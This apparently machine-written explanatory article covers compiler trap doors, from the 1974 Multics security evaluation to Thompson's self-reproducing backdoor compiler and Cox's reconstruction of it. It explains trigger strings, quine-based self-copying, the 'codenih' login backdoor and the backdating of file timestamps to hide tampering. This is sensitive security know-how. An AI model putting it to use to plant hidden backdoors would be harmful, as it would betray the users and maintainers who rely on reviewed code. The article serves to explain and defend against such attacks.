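# Self-reproducing compiler trap doors: from the 1974 Multics report to diverse double-compiling and trained models

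## Source code, compilers and hidden backdoors

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. People usually read the source to find out what a program does, so they depend on the compiler to have translated it faithfully. The compiler is itself a binary that an earlier compiler produced.

A backdoor is a hidden way of making a program do what its owner has not authorised. A compiler trap door is a backdoor in a compiler binary. It makes the compiler insert backdoors into other programs, and it reinserts itself whenever someone recompiles the compiler, while all the source code stays clean. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the idea in a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous with his lecture "Reflections on Trusting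 Trust", and most people now call it the trusting trust attack. Trained neural networks pose a related difficulty, because nobody can read the numbers that determine their behaviour the way a programmer reads source code.

### From text to a running process

Take a C program that prints the sum of two and two:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) {
    printf("%d\n", 2 + 2);
}
```

On Linux the usual compiler is GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection. It first pastes in the contents of `stdio.h`, which describe the printing function `printf`. It then translates the program into assembly language, a textual form of machine instructions, and calls a second program, the assembler, to turn that text into machine code. GCC works out the sum while compiling rather than translating the program line by line, so the binary normally contains the number 4 and no addition.

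The program still lacks the machine code for `printf`, which is in the C library. A linker joins the program's own code to some start-up code, but it usually leaves the C library in a separate file. It also writes into the binary the path of the dynamic linker, which will find that library when the program starts. *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) gives `/lib64/ld-linux-x86-64.so.2` as an example of such a path; a binary with the wrong path does not run. When a user starts the program, the operating system's loader brings the binary into memory, the dynamic linker attaches the C library, and the processor begins to execute the program. The running program, now called a process, prints 4.

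Each of these tools could have changed the outcome. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls assemblers and loaders excellent places for an attacker to work, and also lists libraries and the operating system kernel. Discussions of this attack often use "the compiler" as shorthand for the whole set.

Almost all human review is of source code. Programmers review one another's source, and a few projects go much further. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, has a team that regularly reads through its source looking for holes. Compiler developers and people optimizing code for speed look at assembly. Antivirus programs scan binaries, mostly for known patterns, and specialists take a binary apart when they have some reason to suspect it. Everyone else runs binaries without inspecting them. According to the installation instructions for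 the Go programming language, most users install precompiled packages and never build the tools from source.

### What a backdoor looks like

A login program has to decide whether the password someone typed is the right one. Reduced to two lines of C, the check might be:

```c
if (strcmp(hash(typed), stored) == 0)
    grant_access(user);
```

The system keeps only a scrambled form of the password, so the program scrambles what the user typed and compares the results. The function `strcmp` returns zero when two strings match. Here is the same check with a backdoor:

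```c
if (strcmp(hash(typed), stored) == 0 || strcmp(typed, "marzipan") == 0)
    grant_access(user);
```

The two vertical bars mean "or", so anyone who types "marzipan" now gets into any account. A programmer who reads this line will see the problem at once, because a legitimate login program would not accept the same fixed password for every account.

Every backdoor has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then performs. In this one, the trigger is the typed word and the payload is granting access. Other triggers need no action from the attacker. Roger Duronio, a system administrator at UBS PaineWebber, left a few lines of C on the company's network before he resigned. The trigger was the date, 4 March 2002, and the payload was a command to erase everything. According to Wheeler, more than 1,000 of about 1,500 networked computers began deleting files.

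Testing is a poor way to find a trigger. The altered login program accepts correct passwords and rejects every wrong one except "marzipan". There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, so a tester who types them at random has about a 1 in 209 billion chance of hitting "marzipan" on each try.

The extra condition is much harder to spot in machine code than in source. On an ordinary PC processor, the compiler might turn the altered line into two near-identical groups of instructions, each calling `strcmp`, testing for zero and jumping to the code that grants access. The test and the jump take four bytes, for instance `85 c0 74 1a`. Similar bytes appear wherever a program acts on a zero result, which a large program does in thousands of places. The machine code has no comments, and most released binaries also lack variable names, so a reader has to work out what each comparison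 is for before judging whether it belongs there.

The word "marzipan" would still be in the binary as text, and a search could find it. Some scanning tools look for constants that resemble passwords, or for unexpected calls to the clock or the network. But an attacker can store the word in scrambled form. Wheeler points out that the attacker can also run the same scanners beforehand and revise the code until they report nothing.

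### Correspondence and reproducible builds

Reading the source is only worthwhile if the binary matches it. Under Wheeler's definition, a binary corresponds to its source when it always behaves as the source specifies, provided that the machine and operating system beneath it work correctly. The definition deliberately does not require the source to be harmless, so a binary that faithfully carries out the "marzipan" line corresponds to its source. Correspondence lets a reviewer work on the source with some confidence, but the reviewer still has to check the source for backdoors.

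It is hard to check directly that a binary corresponds to its source. Someone would have to compare the entire binary with the source by hand, or write a tool about as complicated as a compiler to do it. Compiling the source again with a different compiler does not settle the question either, because even two compilers without backdoors will almost certainly produce different machine code, even for the program that prints 4. The two binaries ought to behave alike, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary binaries do.

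Checking whether two files contain the same bits, however, is trivial, and reproducible builds take advantage of this. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified outputs bit for bit. The build environment includes the versions of the tools and libraries and any settings that affect the result.

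Most builds are not reproducible by default. Cox says the most common cause is the current time, since packaging tools copy each file's modification date into the archive. Directory names and the account name of whoever ran the build can also end up in the output. The Go developers removed the last such influences from their compiler and tools in version 1.21.0. Earlier versions could be reproduced with significant effort, but Cox thinks that probably nobody did so. Because a build can be reproducible without anyone having reproduced it, the Open Source Security Foundation's *Reproducible Build* has a separate term, "verified reproducible build", for a result that someone independent has reproduced.

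Cox writes that a matching rebuild proves a published binary free of backdoors that are absent from the source. This holds only if the compiler used for the rebuild is clean. The definition of a reproducible build requires everyone to use the same build environment, which includes the compiler. If two people compile a clean login program with the same altered compiler, both get the same altered login program, bit for bit.

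Clean source code does not guarantee a clean binary, because the compiler could insert a backdoor. It helps less than one might expect to inspect the compiler's source as well, because the compiler's own binary was usually built by an earlier compiler, which could also have inserted one.

### Compilers built by compilers

Many widely used compilers are self-hosting, meaning they are written in the language they compile. A compiler that compiles itself benefits from its own newest optimisations, so it runs faster, and it also serves as a large, demanding test of itself. GCC's build process compiles the compiler repeatedly and checks that successive results agree. This catches many accidental errors, but not a deliberate alteration that carries over from one round to the next.

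A compiler written in the language it compiles can only be built with an existing compiler for that language. Go's compiler was originally a C program. When its developers planned to rewrite it in Go, they acknowledged in their plan for version 1.5 that building the Go tools would now require a working copy of the Go tools, so somebody has to supply an older binary. The compiler that built a given compiler binary is called its parent compiler, and the parent had a parent in turn.

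Three generations of Go show the pattern. The versions here are the minimum ones that Go's installation instructions specify.

| Compiler | Language of its source | Built with |
|---|---|---|
| Go 1.4 | C | a C compiler, such as GCC |
| Go 1.17 | Go | Go 1.4 |
| Go 1.20 | Go | Go 1.17 |

The chain continues through Go 1.22 and Go 1.24 to Go 1.26, and Go (2022) already contains a check that will make 1.26.0 the minimum for building version 1.28. Each row also omits some intermediate steps. The older version compiles the new source once, and the result then compiles the same source again, so the released binary is produced by a compiler of its own version. Some people build the whole chain. *Go-1.26.2*, from Linux From Scratch, a project that teaches readers to assemble a Linux system from source, gives instructions for compiling several older versions in turn, beginning with the one written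 in C.

*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a blog post built around Thompson's original code, argues that this arrangement prevents a backdoor from staying hidden in a binary alone, because the Go compiler never needs to compile itself. The protection depends on anyone being able to discard the existing Go binaries, start again from the C source of Go 1.4 and compare the results. Compiling each version with an older one would not be enough on its own, because an altered Go 1.20 could in principle recognise the source of Go 1.22 and pass the alteration on.

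Building the C compiler GCC requires an existing C++ compiler, and according to GCC's list of prerequisites, GCC 5.4 is new enough. Versions before 10.5 can be built with a compiler for an older form of C++, and versions before 4.8 with one for the 1989 version of C. Someone could therefore use a C compiler of that era to build GCC 4.7, use that to build 5.4, and use 5.4 to build the current version. GCC's Ada compiler needs a working copy of itself. Each of these chains begins with a binary that somebody must have produced by hand, and hardly anyone who installs a compiler today knows which binaries came in between.

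### Three failures that look alike

A user whose login program accepts the password "marzipan" cannot tell from the program's behaviour how the backdoor got there. It could have been inserted in three different ways, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

| Failure | Does reading the program's source reveal it? | Does rebuilding with the usual tools reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious source | Yes, if the reader is careful enough | No, the rebuilt binary matches |
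| Tampered binary | No | Yes, if the build is reproducible |
| A tool that tampers with what it builds | No | No, the tool does the same again |

When source code is malicious, the backdoor is in its text. From 1994, Borland shipped its database program InterBase with an account called "politically" whose password was "correct", and users could neither change nor delete the account through normal commands. InterBase's founder, who had left before 1994, thought a colleague had added it so that two parts of the database could communicate. Borland released the source in July 2000, and outside developers found the account in less than six months. Careful attackers make the text look innocent. In 2003 somebody tried to slip two lines into the Linux kernel that used `=`, which assigns a value in C, where a reader would expect `==`, which compares two values. By Wheeler's account, the project's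 configuration management tools flagged a discrepancy immediately, and the developers soon recognised an attack.

An attacker can tamper with a binary by replacing or editing the file after compilation. Cox considers this the least visible way to attack an open-source project, since the published source never changes. Reproducible builds are the right defence, because an independent rebuild will differ from the tampered file on the download server. Even without that check, the attack tends not to last, because compiling the next release from clean source often removes it.

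In the remaining case, the source is clean and nobody touched the finished file, but the compiler or another build tool added the backdoor during the build. Build tools can also add code without an attacker. In 2016, according to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, people discovered that an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio had been quietly inserting telemetry calls, which report on a program's use, into the programs it compiled. The programmers' own source code showed no sign of these calls.

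If the instructions for tampering are in the compiler's source, a reviewer can find them. If only the compiler's binary is altered, a different compiler could build a clean replacement from the published source. But the owner normally rebuilds with the altered compiler. When it compiles the clean source of its successor, the trap door recognises that source and inserts itself again, so a rebuild that would remove ordinary tampering leaves the backdoor in place.

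Wheeler attributes the problem to the lack of any practical way to verify independently that a compiler binary corresponds to its source. He developed diverse double-compiling to provide such a test, using a second compiler to check the first.

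## The compiler trap door in the 1974 Air Force report on Multics

Air Force officers Karger and Schell described the compiler trap door in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), decades before Wheeler proposed his test for one. They evaluated Multics, a time-sharing operating system, which lets many people use one large computer at once. MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began it in 1965, according to *Multics timeline 1965-2014*, and by the early 1970s Honeywell was selling it. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted a single machine for users at every level of classification from unclassified to top secret. The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen Multics for this purpose, but Honeywell declined because it considered the system secure enough already. Between March 1972 and June 1973, a team of Air Force staff, with support from the research contractor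 MITRE, tried to break into Multics to find evidence that it was not secure enough.

Multics arranged programs in eight rings of privilege, numbered 0 to 7. Ring 0 held the supervisor, the part of the operating system that controls access to everything else. Tom Van Vleck, who helped design Multics and administered the system at MIT, writes in *B2 Security Evaluation* that ring 0 had about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, mostly in the high-level language PL/I. The Air Force team found a supervisor routine that handled its arguments incorrectly and used it to make ring 0 overwrite parts of itself. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck recalls a meeting at Honeywell where the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper.

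An attacker who relies on a flaw like this can lose access whenever the maintainers repair it. Section 3.4.5 of the report covers what an attacker could install before the repair to keep access afterward.

### From a patched binary to a patched compiler

The simplest thing to change is the object code, the report's term for a compiled binary. Multics maintainers read listings, which the compiler produces as it translates the source. Editing the object code afterwards doesn't change the listing, so a maintainer could find the edit only by comparing the two bit by bit. But the edit lasts only until someone next compiles that module from clean source.

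Karger and Schell therefore suggested that maintainers recompile every module at regular intervals, whether or not they suspected anything. They also pointed out that this could help an attacker who had also changed the source, since recompiling would put the altered source into service. Source changes appear in listings, so the attacker has to disguise them, perhaps as a small adjustment to a complicated algorithm. The attacker also has to make the same change in every copy of the module, or a simple file comparison will reveal it.

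A compiler trap door lets an attacker insert trap doors into the operating system without changing its source. The attacker alters the PL/I compiler to check whether the module it is compiling belongs to ring 0. If it does, the compiler adds a trap door to the object code and omits the extra instructions from the listing. Recompiling all of Multics then installs trap doors instead of removing them.

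The trap door could survive "even when the compiler is recompiled", because the PL/I compiler was self-hosting. The 1974 report explains little beyond this. In their 2002 retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell added that the trap door would survive by recognising when the PL/I compiler was compiling itself.

A footnote extends the argument to assemblers. The attack does not depend on a high-level language, so a project that wrote its whole system in assembly language would face the same problem with its assembler.

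The report also describes a variant in which the attacker changes the system's initialization code so that it inserts other trap doors each time the machine starts. The modules on disk can be clean, and recompiling them does not help, because the initialization code alters them after they are loaded. Karger and Schell expected such a trap door to escape notice because initialization is usually complicated and few people understand it. In 2002 they counted boot-sector viruses, which run when a computer starts, as a fulfilment of this prediction.

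The compiler trap door was only a proposal, and nobody on the project altered the PL/I compiler. Van Vleck remembers the passage as "a few lines" in a long report. The report's appendices contain six program listings, including a working trap door in one supervisor routine and tools for reading and patching memory, but no modified compiler.

### The trap door in the 645

The team did build an object-code trap door, the kind that recompiling removes. They planted it in the version of Multics that ran on the Honeywell 645, the machine then in use at MIT. The Air Force had a second 645 at its Rome Air Development Center in New York State, and the team debugged its programs there before using them on the MIT system. A defender watching the MIT machine would therefore have seen few of the failed attempts that usually give an intruder away.

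The trap door was in a supervisor routine called `check$device_name`. (In Multics notation, the part before the dollar sign names a program segment, and the part after it names an entry point into that segment.) The added instructions compared a value supplied by the caller with a 72-bit key. If the two differed, the routine ran normally. If they matched, the caller could read and write memory that the supervisor was supposed to protect. Van Vleck says the tool the team installed could patch any location and read any file.

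A 72-bit key has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible values, so it kept out other intruders as well as testers. Karger and Schell later argued that any serious trap door would have such a trigger, so quality assurance and hired hackers are "utterly useless" at finding one. That seems right for tests that only feed inputs to a program, but not for a person who reads the machine code. In 1973, however, nobody had a reason to read the machine code of `check$device_name`.

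Multics did almost no auditing beyond recording when each file was last changed. The team wrote a program to set these dates back, so that the altered module appeared as old as the original. The report includes the program in an appendix.

The team had first put the trap door in a routine called `del_dir_tree`. The maintainers then planned to recompile that routine for a new release, system 18.0. This would have erased the trap door, so the team moved it to `check$device_name`. The episode illustrates the weakness that section 3.4.5 describes in general terms. To keep an object-code trap door in place, the attackers had to follow the maintainers' plans and act before each recompilation, which an altered compiler would have made unnecessary.

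### A disarmed trap door reaches the Pentagon

The trap door in the 645 never left the site where the team planted it. Honeywell was replacing the 645 with the 6180, which enforced the rings in hardware. So the team ran another test on the 6180 to see whether a manufacturer would distribute a trap door to its own customers.

The team put this trap door into the `hcs_$set_ring_brackets_` routine on the 6180 development system at MIT. Ring brackets determine which rings may read, write or execute a segment, so a working trap door here could have given an ordinary program the privileges of the supervisor. The team disarmed the trap door before installing it, and according to Karger and Schell, someone would have had to change one instruction to make it harmful.

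Honeywell shipped the altered routine, and the team confirmed that it had reached the 6180 at the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon. The 1974 report hints at the experiment in its brief preview of the 6180, but according to the retrospective, nobody found the trap door until about a year after publication, when the routine returned an unexpected error during an intensive security audit by General Motors of its own Multics installation.

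The other published account differs. Van Vleck writes on multicians.org, a Multics history website, that "No back door was ever discovered in any 6180 Multics." He also says the move to the 6180 led the developers to find and remove many software security bugs. He may have meant that nobody found a back door an intruder could use, which would be compatible with a disarmed one at General Motors. Or he may have written the sentence before he knew of the experiment, since his page dates from 1993 and the retrospective from 2002.

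The retrospective is the better evidence on whether the discovery took place, because Karger and Schell were describing their own work and name the routine and two places where it turned up. They also cite a history of the General Motors installation, on the same website as Van Vleck's account, that describes the discovery. They correct that history for crediting MITRE with planting the trap door.

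Elsewhere in the retrospective, however, they say that they left no trap doors behind when the analysis ended, and that they delayed publication until every penetration the report describes had been repaired. A trap door that turned up at General Motors a year after publication does not fit easily with the first statement. Perhaps they regarded the 6180 work as a separate and continuing project, or did not count a disarmed trap door, but they do not say so.

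They also say the test showed that a manufacturer could be made to distribute a trap door to "every customer in the world". They name only two sites, the Pentagon and General Motors, but two are enough to show that Honeywell's checks did not stop an unauthorised change made on the development machine. The test is not direct evidence about compilers, but it is relevant to the compiler trap door because an attacker who wants to reach many sites has to get an altered compiler into the official release, and the test showed that an alteration to that release could get through.

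### What a compiler trap door would have cost

Section 3.5 of the report lists the estimated labour and computer time for each task. The trap door in `check$device_name` took 18 man-hours and $80 of computer time. All the tasks in the table came to 257 man-hours and $1,560.

Karger and Schell had not built a compiler trap door, so they had no measurement of its cost. They considered it much more complex than the others, because the attacker would need to know in detail how the compiler worked, and estimated the cost at "perhaps five times" the level in section 3.5. They did not say which figure to multiply. The last two rows below are calculated from their numbers and do not appear in the report.

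| Work | Man-hours | Computer time |
|---|---|---|
| Trap door in `check$device_name` | 18 | $80 |
| All tasks in the table | 257 | $1,560 |
| Compiler trap door at five times the planted one (arithmetic) | 90 | $400 |
| Compiler trap door at five times all tasks (arithmetic) | 1,285 | $7,800 |

The lower reading is a little over two weeks' work for one person at 40 hours a week, and the higher is about 32 weeks. Karger and Schell were comparing the compiler trap door with other trap doors, which favours the lower reading, but they refer to the section as a whole, which favours the higher. The difference matters little to their argument, because they thought a foreign agent would regard even several hundred times their costs as nominal.

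A better reason to be careful with these numbers is that Schell and Karger already knew Multics when they did the job in 18 hours. Both had worked on it at MIT, Schell as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate. They had left before anyone planned the analysis, and they say they used no privileged accounts to break into the MIT machine. Like any other user of that machine, they had permission to read the Multics source code. A stranger could have learned what they knew, but the table does not include the time for that.

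### Source delivery and the Class A1 rule

Karger and Schell claim two practical consequences for this part of their work, besides having given Ken Thompson the idea for his compiler.

The Pentagon's contract for Multics required Honeywell to deliver the source code so that the Data Services Center could recompile the system itself. Van Vleck, who was on the supplying side, confirms that the Air Force insisted on receiving "source of everything". In principle, Air Force staff could then read every line and build their own binaries, which would have removed any trap door that existed only in Honeywell's object code.

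Van Vleck also points out that recompiling the whole system would not have removed a compiler trap door, because the Air Force would still have used Honeywell's PL/I compiler. He thought the Air Force could avoid this only by writing a PL/I compiler from scratch. Neither account mentions whether the Data Services Center ever recompiled the whole system.

According to Karger and Schell, the compiler trap door was also the basis for a rule in the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for judging the security of computer systems. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, published the Orange Book in August 1983. Its classes run from D up to A1, and the rule belongs to Class A1. It requires developers to generate new versions of a system from source, using a compiler under strict configuration control. Configuration control means keeping a record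 of every version of a program and of who changed it, and allowing no change without approval.

This is the authors' own account of their influence, though Schell was in a position to know. Van Vleck lists him among the architects of the Orange Book, and Schell was deputy director of the center that issued it, a post he discusses in Yost (2012), *Col. Roger R. Schell (USAF, ret.) Interview*.

The rule makes it harder for someone to swap an altered compiler for the approved one, which is roughly what the Air Force team had done to a supervisor routine at MIT. But configuration control protects the compiler only after the records begin. If the approved binary already contains a trap door, the developers will guard that binary and use it to build every later version. A compiler can satisfy the rule even if no one has shown that its binary corresponds to its source.

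Few systems had to meet the rule. Class A1 also demanded formal methods of design and verification, and there was no attempt to qualify Multics for it. An earlier project to rebuild Multics around a small security kernel, intended to meet what later became the A1 requirements, ended after the Air Force ordered a stop to its computer security work in August 1976. The standard version of Multics was rated B2, two classes below A1, in 1985.

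## How Ken Thompson's compiler copied its own backdoor

Karger and Schell proposed a compiler trap door but did not build one. Ken Thompson read about the idea in their report and built one at Bell Labs, probably in early 1975. He explained it in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. In the printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), he called it "the cutest program I ever wrote" and described it in three stages: a program that prints its own source code, a compiler that retains a fact no longer in its source code, and a compiler that uses both tricks to preserve a backdoor.

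### A program that prints itself

Programmers now call a program that prints its own source code a quine. Putting the whole program in quotation marks inside a print statement does not work, because the quoted text would have to include the print statement with its own quoted text, and so on without end. A quine instead stores its text once, with a gap where the stored text itself belongs, and uses that text twice. Here is a short one in the Python language:

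```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap in `s` with `s` itself and prints the result.

The output begins with `s = `, copied from the template. At the gap, Python prints the entire template in quotation marks, which completes the first line of the program. It then prints the line break and the second line, `print(s % s)`, so the output is identical to the source.

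A quine can also carry code that has nothing to do with copying. This one adds two and two and still prints exactly its own source:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)\nx = 2 + 2'
print(s % s)
x = 2 + 2
```

The quine in Thompson's lecture is a longer C program with the same structure. It starts with an array that holds the characters of the rest of the program, and the code below prints that array twice, once as a list of numbers and once as text. (Strictly speaking, his program prints a quine rather than itself, because he typed characters in the array as symbols such as `'\n'` and the program prints their numeric codes.) Thompson pointed out two properties that he needed later: another program can easily write such a quine, and the quine can carry any amount of "excess baggage", which in his compiler was the backdoor.

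### A number that disappears from the source

C programmers type `\n` inside a piece of text to mean a new line. The compiler has to replace those two characters with the code for a new line, which is 10 on most machines. In a C compiler written in C, the instruction for doing so can look like this:

```c
if (c == 'n')
    return '\n';
```

This appears to define `\n` as `\n`. It works because the older binary that compiles this line already replaces `\n` with 10.

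Thompson's example was adding a new symbol, `\v`, for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. If he writes `return '\v';` in the compiler's source, the existing compiler rejects the line because it doesn't recognize `\v`. So he first writes `return 11;`, compiles the compiler and installs the new binary. He can then change the line to `return '\v';`, and the new binary accepts it and fills in the 11.

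After that, this part of the source no longer contains the number 11, but every later binary does, because each gets it from the binary that compiled it. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. Readers can look up `\v` in a table of character codes, but no such table lists a backdoor that the compiler has "learned" in the same way.

### Two insertions

The lecture has a simplified compiler in which a function called `compile` handles the source. Thompson adds two tests to it:

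```c
if (match(s, "pattern1")) {
    compile("bug1");
    return;
}
if (match(s, "pattern2")) {
    compile("bug2");
    return;
}
```

The text `pattern1` occurs in the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. When the compiler finds this text, it compiles `bug1` instead, and the resulting `login` accepts both the correct password and one known to Thompson. If he had stopped there, anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed the test for `pattern1`, and could have removed the backdoor by deleting the test and recompiling.

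The text `pattern2` occurs in the compiler's source. Its replacement, `bug2`, is a quine that reproduces both tests along with itself. Thompson compiles the altered source once with the ordinary compiler, installs the binary and then deletes both tests from the source. The next time anyone compiles the clean source, the installed binary inserts both tests into the new binary.

This can be written as a fixed point, an input that an operation returns unchanged. The operation here is rebuilding the compiler from its clean source. Let *b*(*s*) be the binary that compiler *b* produces from source *s*. Let C be the clean compiler source, K a clean compiler binary and A the altered one, and suppose that builds are reproducible. Then:

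- K(C) = K
- A(C) = A
- A(`login` source) = `login` with the backdoor
- A(*s*) = K(*s*) for any other source *s*

The same clean source therefore has at least two fixed points. A maintainer who rebuilds the compiler and gets identical bits knows the binary is one of them, but not which one. GCC's comparison of successive builds has the same limitation.

### Why any payload can copy itself

This technique does not depend on the C language or the `login` program. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, guarantees that a self-copying version exists for any payload. A programmer can write a program as if it will receive its own complete text as input, and a mechanical procedure then turns it into an ordinary program that doesn't need that input.

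Suppose an attacker writes a program Q that takes two inputs, a text *x* and a source file *y*. Q compiles *y* normally in most cases. If *y* is the source of `login`, Q adds the backdoor, and if *y* is the source of the compiler, Q outputs *x*. The attacker wants *x* to be the text of the very program that is running. The construction goes as follows:

1. Define paste(*x*) as the program made by taking a two-input program *x* and fixing its first input to be *x*'s own text. Running paste(*x*) on *y* gives the same result as running *x* on the pair (*x*, *y*).
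2. Define D as the program that, given *x* and *y*, runs Q on paste(*x*) and *y*.
3. Let P be paste(D).
4. Running P on *y* means running D on (D, *y*). By the definition of D, that means running Q on paste(D) and *y*. But paste(D) is P, so the result is Q(P, *y*).

P therefore does what Q would do if given P's own text. In the Python quine, the expression `s % s` does the pasting. The construction works for any program Q, so the attacker can replace the password with a date, an erase command or code for anything else a program can do.

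The theorem deals only with copying. The attacker still needs a rule that lets Q recognise the compiler's source, and Thompson's rule was easy to break.

### The code in nih.a

At a Linux conference in California in March 2023, Thompson said he still had the code and nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, one of the developers of Go, watched the recording that September and asked Thompson for the code. Thompson sent him an archive called `nih.a`, for "not invented here", which contains 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox published both with notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*.

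Cox (2023), in *trusting trust code*, told a Unix history mailing list that a copy of the file was already public. It was in a set of tapes from Dennis Ritchie, Thompson's collaborator on Unix, that an archive had posted that summer, but no one had noticed it.

The code fits the C compiler of the Sixth Edition of Unix. It is in the preprocessor, the part of a compiler that reads the source and pastes in files such as `stdio.h` before translation begins. Each time the altered compiler reads a line, it calls a function named `codenih`, which skips any leading tabs and compares the rest with four fixed strings. If one matches, `codenih` adds text to the line in memory but leaves the file on disk unchanged. The rest of the compiler then translates the longer line as ordinary C.

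| Text that `codenih` looks for | Where it occurs | Required value of `nihflg` | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` | `login.c` | any | Add the password backdoor |
| `av[4] = "-P";` | `cc.c` | any | Add 1 to `nihflg` |
| `while(getline()) {` | `cc.c` | 1 | Add `codenih();` and add 1 to `nihflg` |
| `fflush(obuf);` | `cc.c` | 2 | Add `repronih();` and add 1 to `nihflg` |

The file `cc.c` is the compiler source file that contains the preprocessor. The variable `nihflg` counts signs that the compiler is reading this file. It is needed because a line such as `while(getline()) {` could easily occur in an unrelated program, and adding a call to `codenih` there would break that program. The assignment to `av[4]` is much more distinctive, so the code acts on the other lines only after it has seen that one.

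In `login.c`, the matched line scrambles the password that the user has just typed. The backdoor goes directly after it. With a line break added, it begins:

```c
for(c=0;c<8;c++)
    if("codenih"[c]!=pwbuf[c]) goto x1x;
```

The loop compares the typed password with "codenih", including the zero byte that ends it. If any character differs, the program jumps to `x1x`, a label at the end of the added code, and checks the password in the usual way. If they all match, the code moves one pointer to the end of the scrambled password and the other to the colon after the stored password. That is where a successful comparison would have left them, so the code that follows accepts the password.

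The compiler has an option that prints the preprocessor's output and stops. Anyone using it would otherwise see the added text, so `codenih` does nothing when that option is on.

A function called `repronih` does the copying. It runs when the altered compiler has finished reading a file, and returns at once unless `nihflg` is 3. Otherwise it adds the complete text of Thompson's additions to the end of the compiler source in memory. It gets this text from an array called `nihstr`, which holds the additions as numbers, with a percent sign at the place where the array's own contents belong. `repronih` goes through the array in five phases:

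1. It prints the text before the percent sign.
2. It returns to the beginning and prints the code of each character before the percent sign, as a number.
3. It continues with the codes of the percent sign and everything after it.
4. It returns to the beginning again and skips to the percent sign without printing anything.
5. It prints the text after the percent sign.

This works like the Python quine, with the percent sign in place of `%r`. Elsewhere in the code, Thompson writes the percent sign as its numeric code, 045 in base eight, so that the sign itself occurs only once. The script builds the first copy of the array by editing the C file. Without its tabs, that file is 1,163 bytes. Filling in the array brings it to 7,576 bytes, of which 6,414 are the list of numbers.

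### Rebuilding from clean source

Cox ran the code in a simulator he had written for Sixth Edition programs. He used the original binary to build a clean compiler and an altered one, then compiled the same clean `cc.c` with each.

| Compiler used | Source | Size of the resulting compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Original binary | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Original binary | Altered | 12,918 bytes |
| Clean compiler | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
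| Altered compiler | Clean | 12,918 bytes |

The 12,918-byte binary built from clean source differed from the altered compiler in six bytes. The difference was harmless and came from the source file's name, which the binary includes. Cox had named the altered file `ccevil.c`. He then compiled `cc.c` with the new binary and got identical bits, which demonstrates the equation A(C) = A on a simulated machine.

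Cox then installed the altered compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and `login` from clean source, and typed "codenih" to log in as root, the account with full control of a Unix system. The altered compiler is about 20 percent larger than the clean one, which would clearly warn anyone who knew the right size. But a maintainer who rebuilt it would get 12,918 bytes every time, and would need the size from another machine to notice the difference.

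Cox had expected something more complicated that matched patterns in the compiler's internal representation of a program, but it was enough to edit the source text as the compiler read it. Karger and Schell also expected a compiler trap door to be much more complex than their others. Thompson's code is short, which suggests that they overestimated the difficulty, though he knew this compiler very well and a line count does not measure the time he spent.

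To show that the method still works, Cox wrote a version for the Go compiler. It intercepts source files before they reach the parser, the part of the compiler that analyses their structure. It changes the message in a program that prints "hello, world" to "backdoored!", and it inserts itself into the parser's own source. Cox installed the altered compiler, restored the clean source and installed the compiler again. The test program still printed "backdoored!". The Go compiler compiled itself in this demonstration, which Go's release process avoids by building each version with an older one.

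### The compiler at PWB

Two facts limit when Thompson could have written the surviving code. The code does not work in the Fifth Edition of Unix, released in June 1974, because that edition's preprocessor ignored files that did not begin with `#`, and the compiler's own source did not begin with one. The dates stored in the archive show that Thompson last changed both files on 19 June 1975. Cox thinks Thompson most likely did the work as a whole in early 1975.

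The compiler went to the Programmer's Workbench group (PWB), another Unix group at Bell Labs. Cox concluded this after comparing many accounts, and John Mashey, who used the affected PWB machines, says the same. Some accounts, including 3OHA's *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022), name the Unix Support Group instead.

Mashey and Ritchie both described the episode on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, on 4 November 1982, almost a year before the lecture. Ritchie (1982), in *Joy of reproduction*, wrote that "we actually installed this on one of the other systems at the Labs". Mashey's reply survives because Plotnick (1983) reposted both messages in *Need trojan horse info*. Mashey explained that PWB always had to take the compiler's source and binary together from Thompson's group, because C was changing so quickly that an old compiler often could not compile the newest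 compiler source. He thought this helped the trap considerably.

Accounts of the handover differ slightly. Doug McIlroy, another Bell Labs researcher, remembered that someone at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and took it. Thompson said in 2023 that he "got somebody to steal it from me" and then watched to see whether they would find the backdoor. Both accounts could be true if Thompson left the compiler where PWB would see it.

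There is less agreement about how PWB noticed the trap door and how it ended. McIlroy gave his recollection in a 2021 mailing-list exchange that included Thompson. Linderman added his own memory to that exchange in *Thompson trojan put into practice* (2021).

| Witness | What PWB noticed | How the trap door ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie, 1982 | Does not say | Someone copied in a preprocessor binary from another system after several months |
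| Mashey, 1982 | A name in the binary that never appeared in the source | Does not say |
| Thompson, 2021 | The compiler grew by a byte when it compiled itself | PWB experimented until the self-copying broke |
| Linderman, 2021 | Larry Wehr found a function name missing from the source, possibly after noticing the growth | Does not say |

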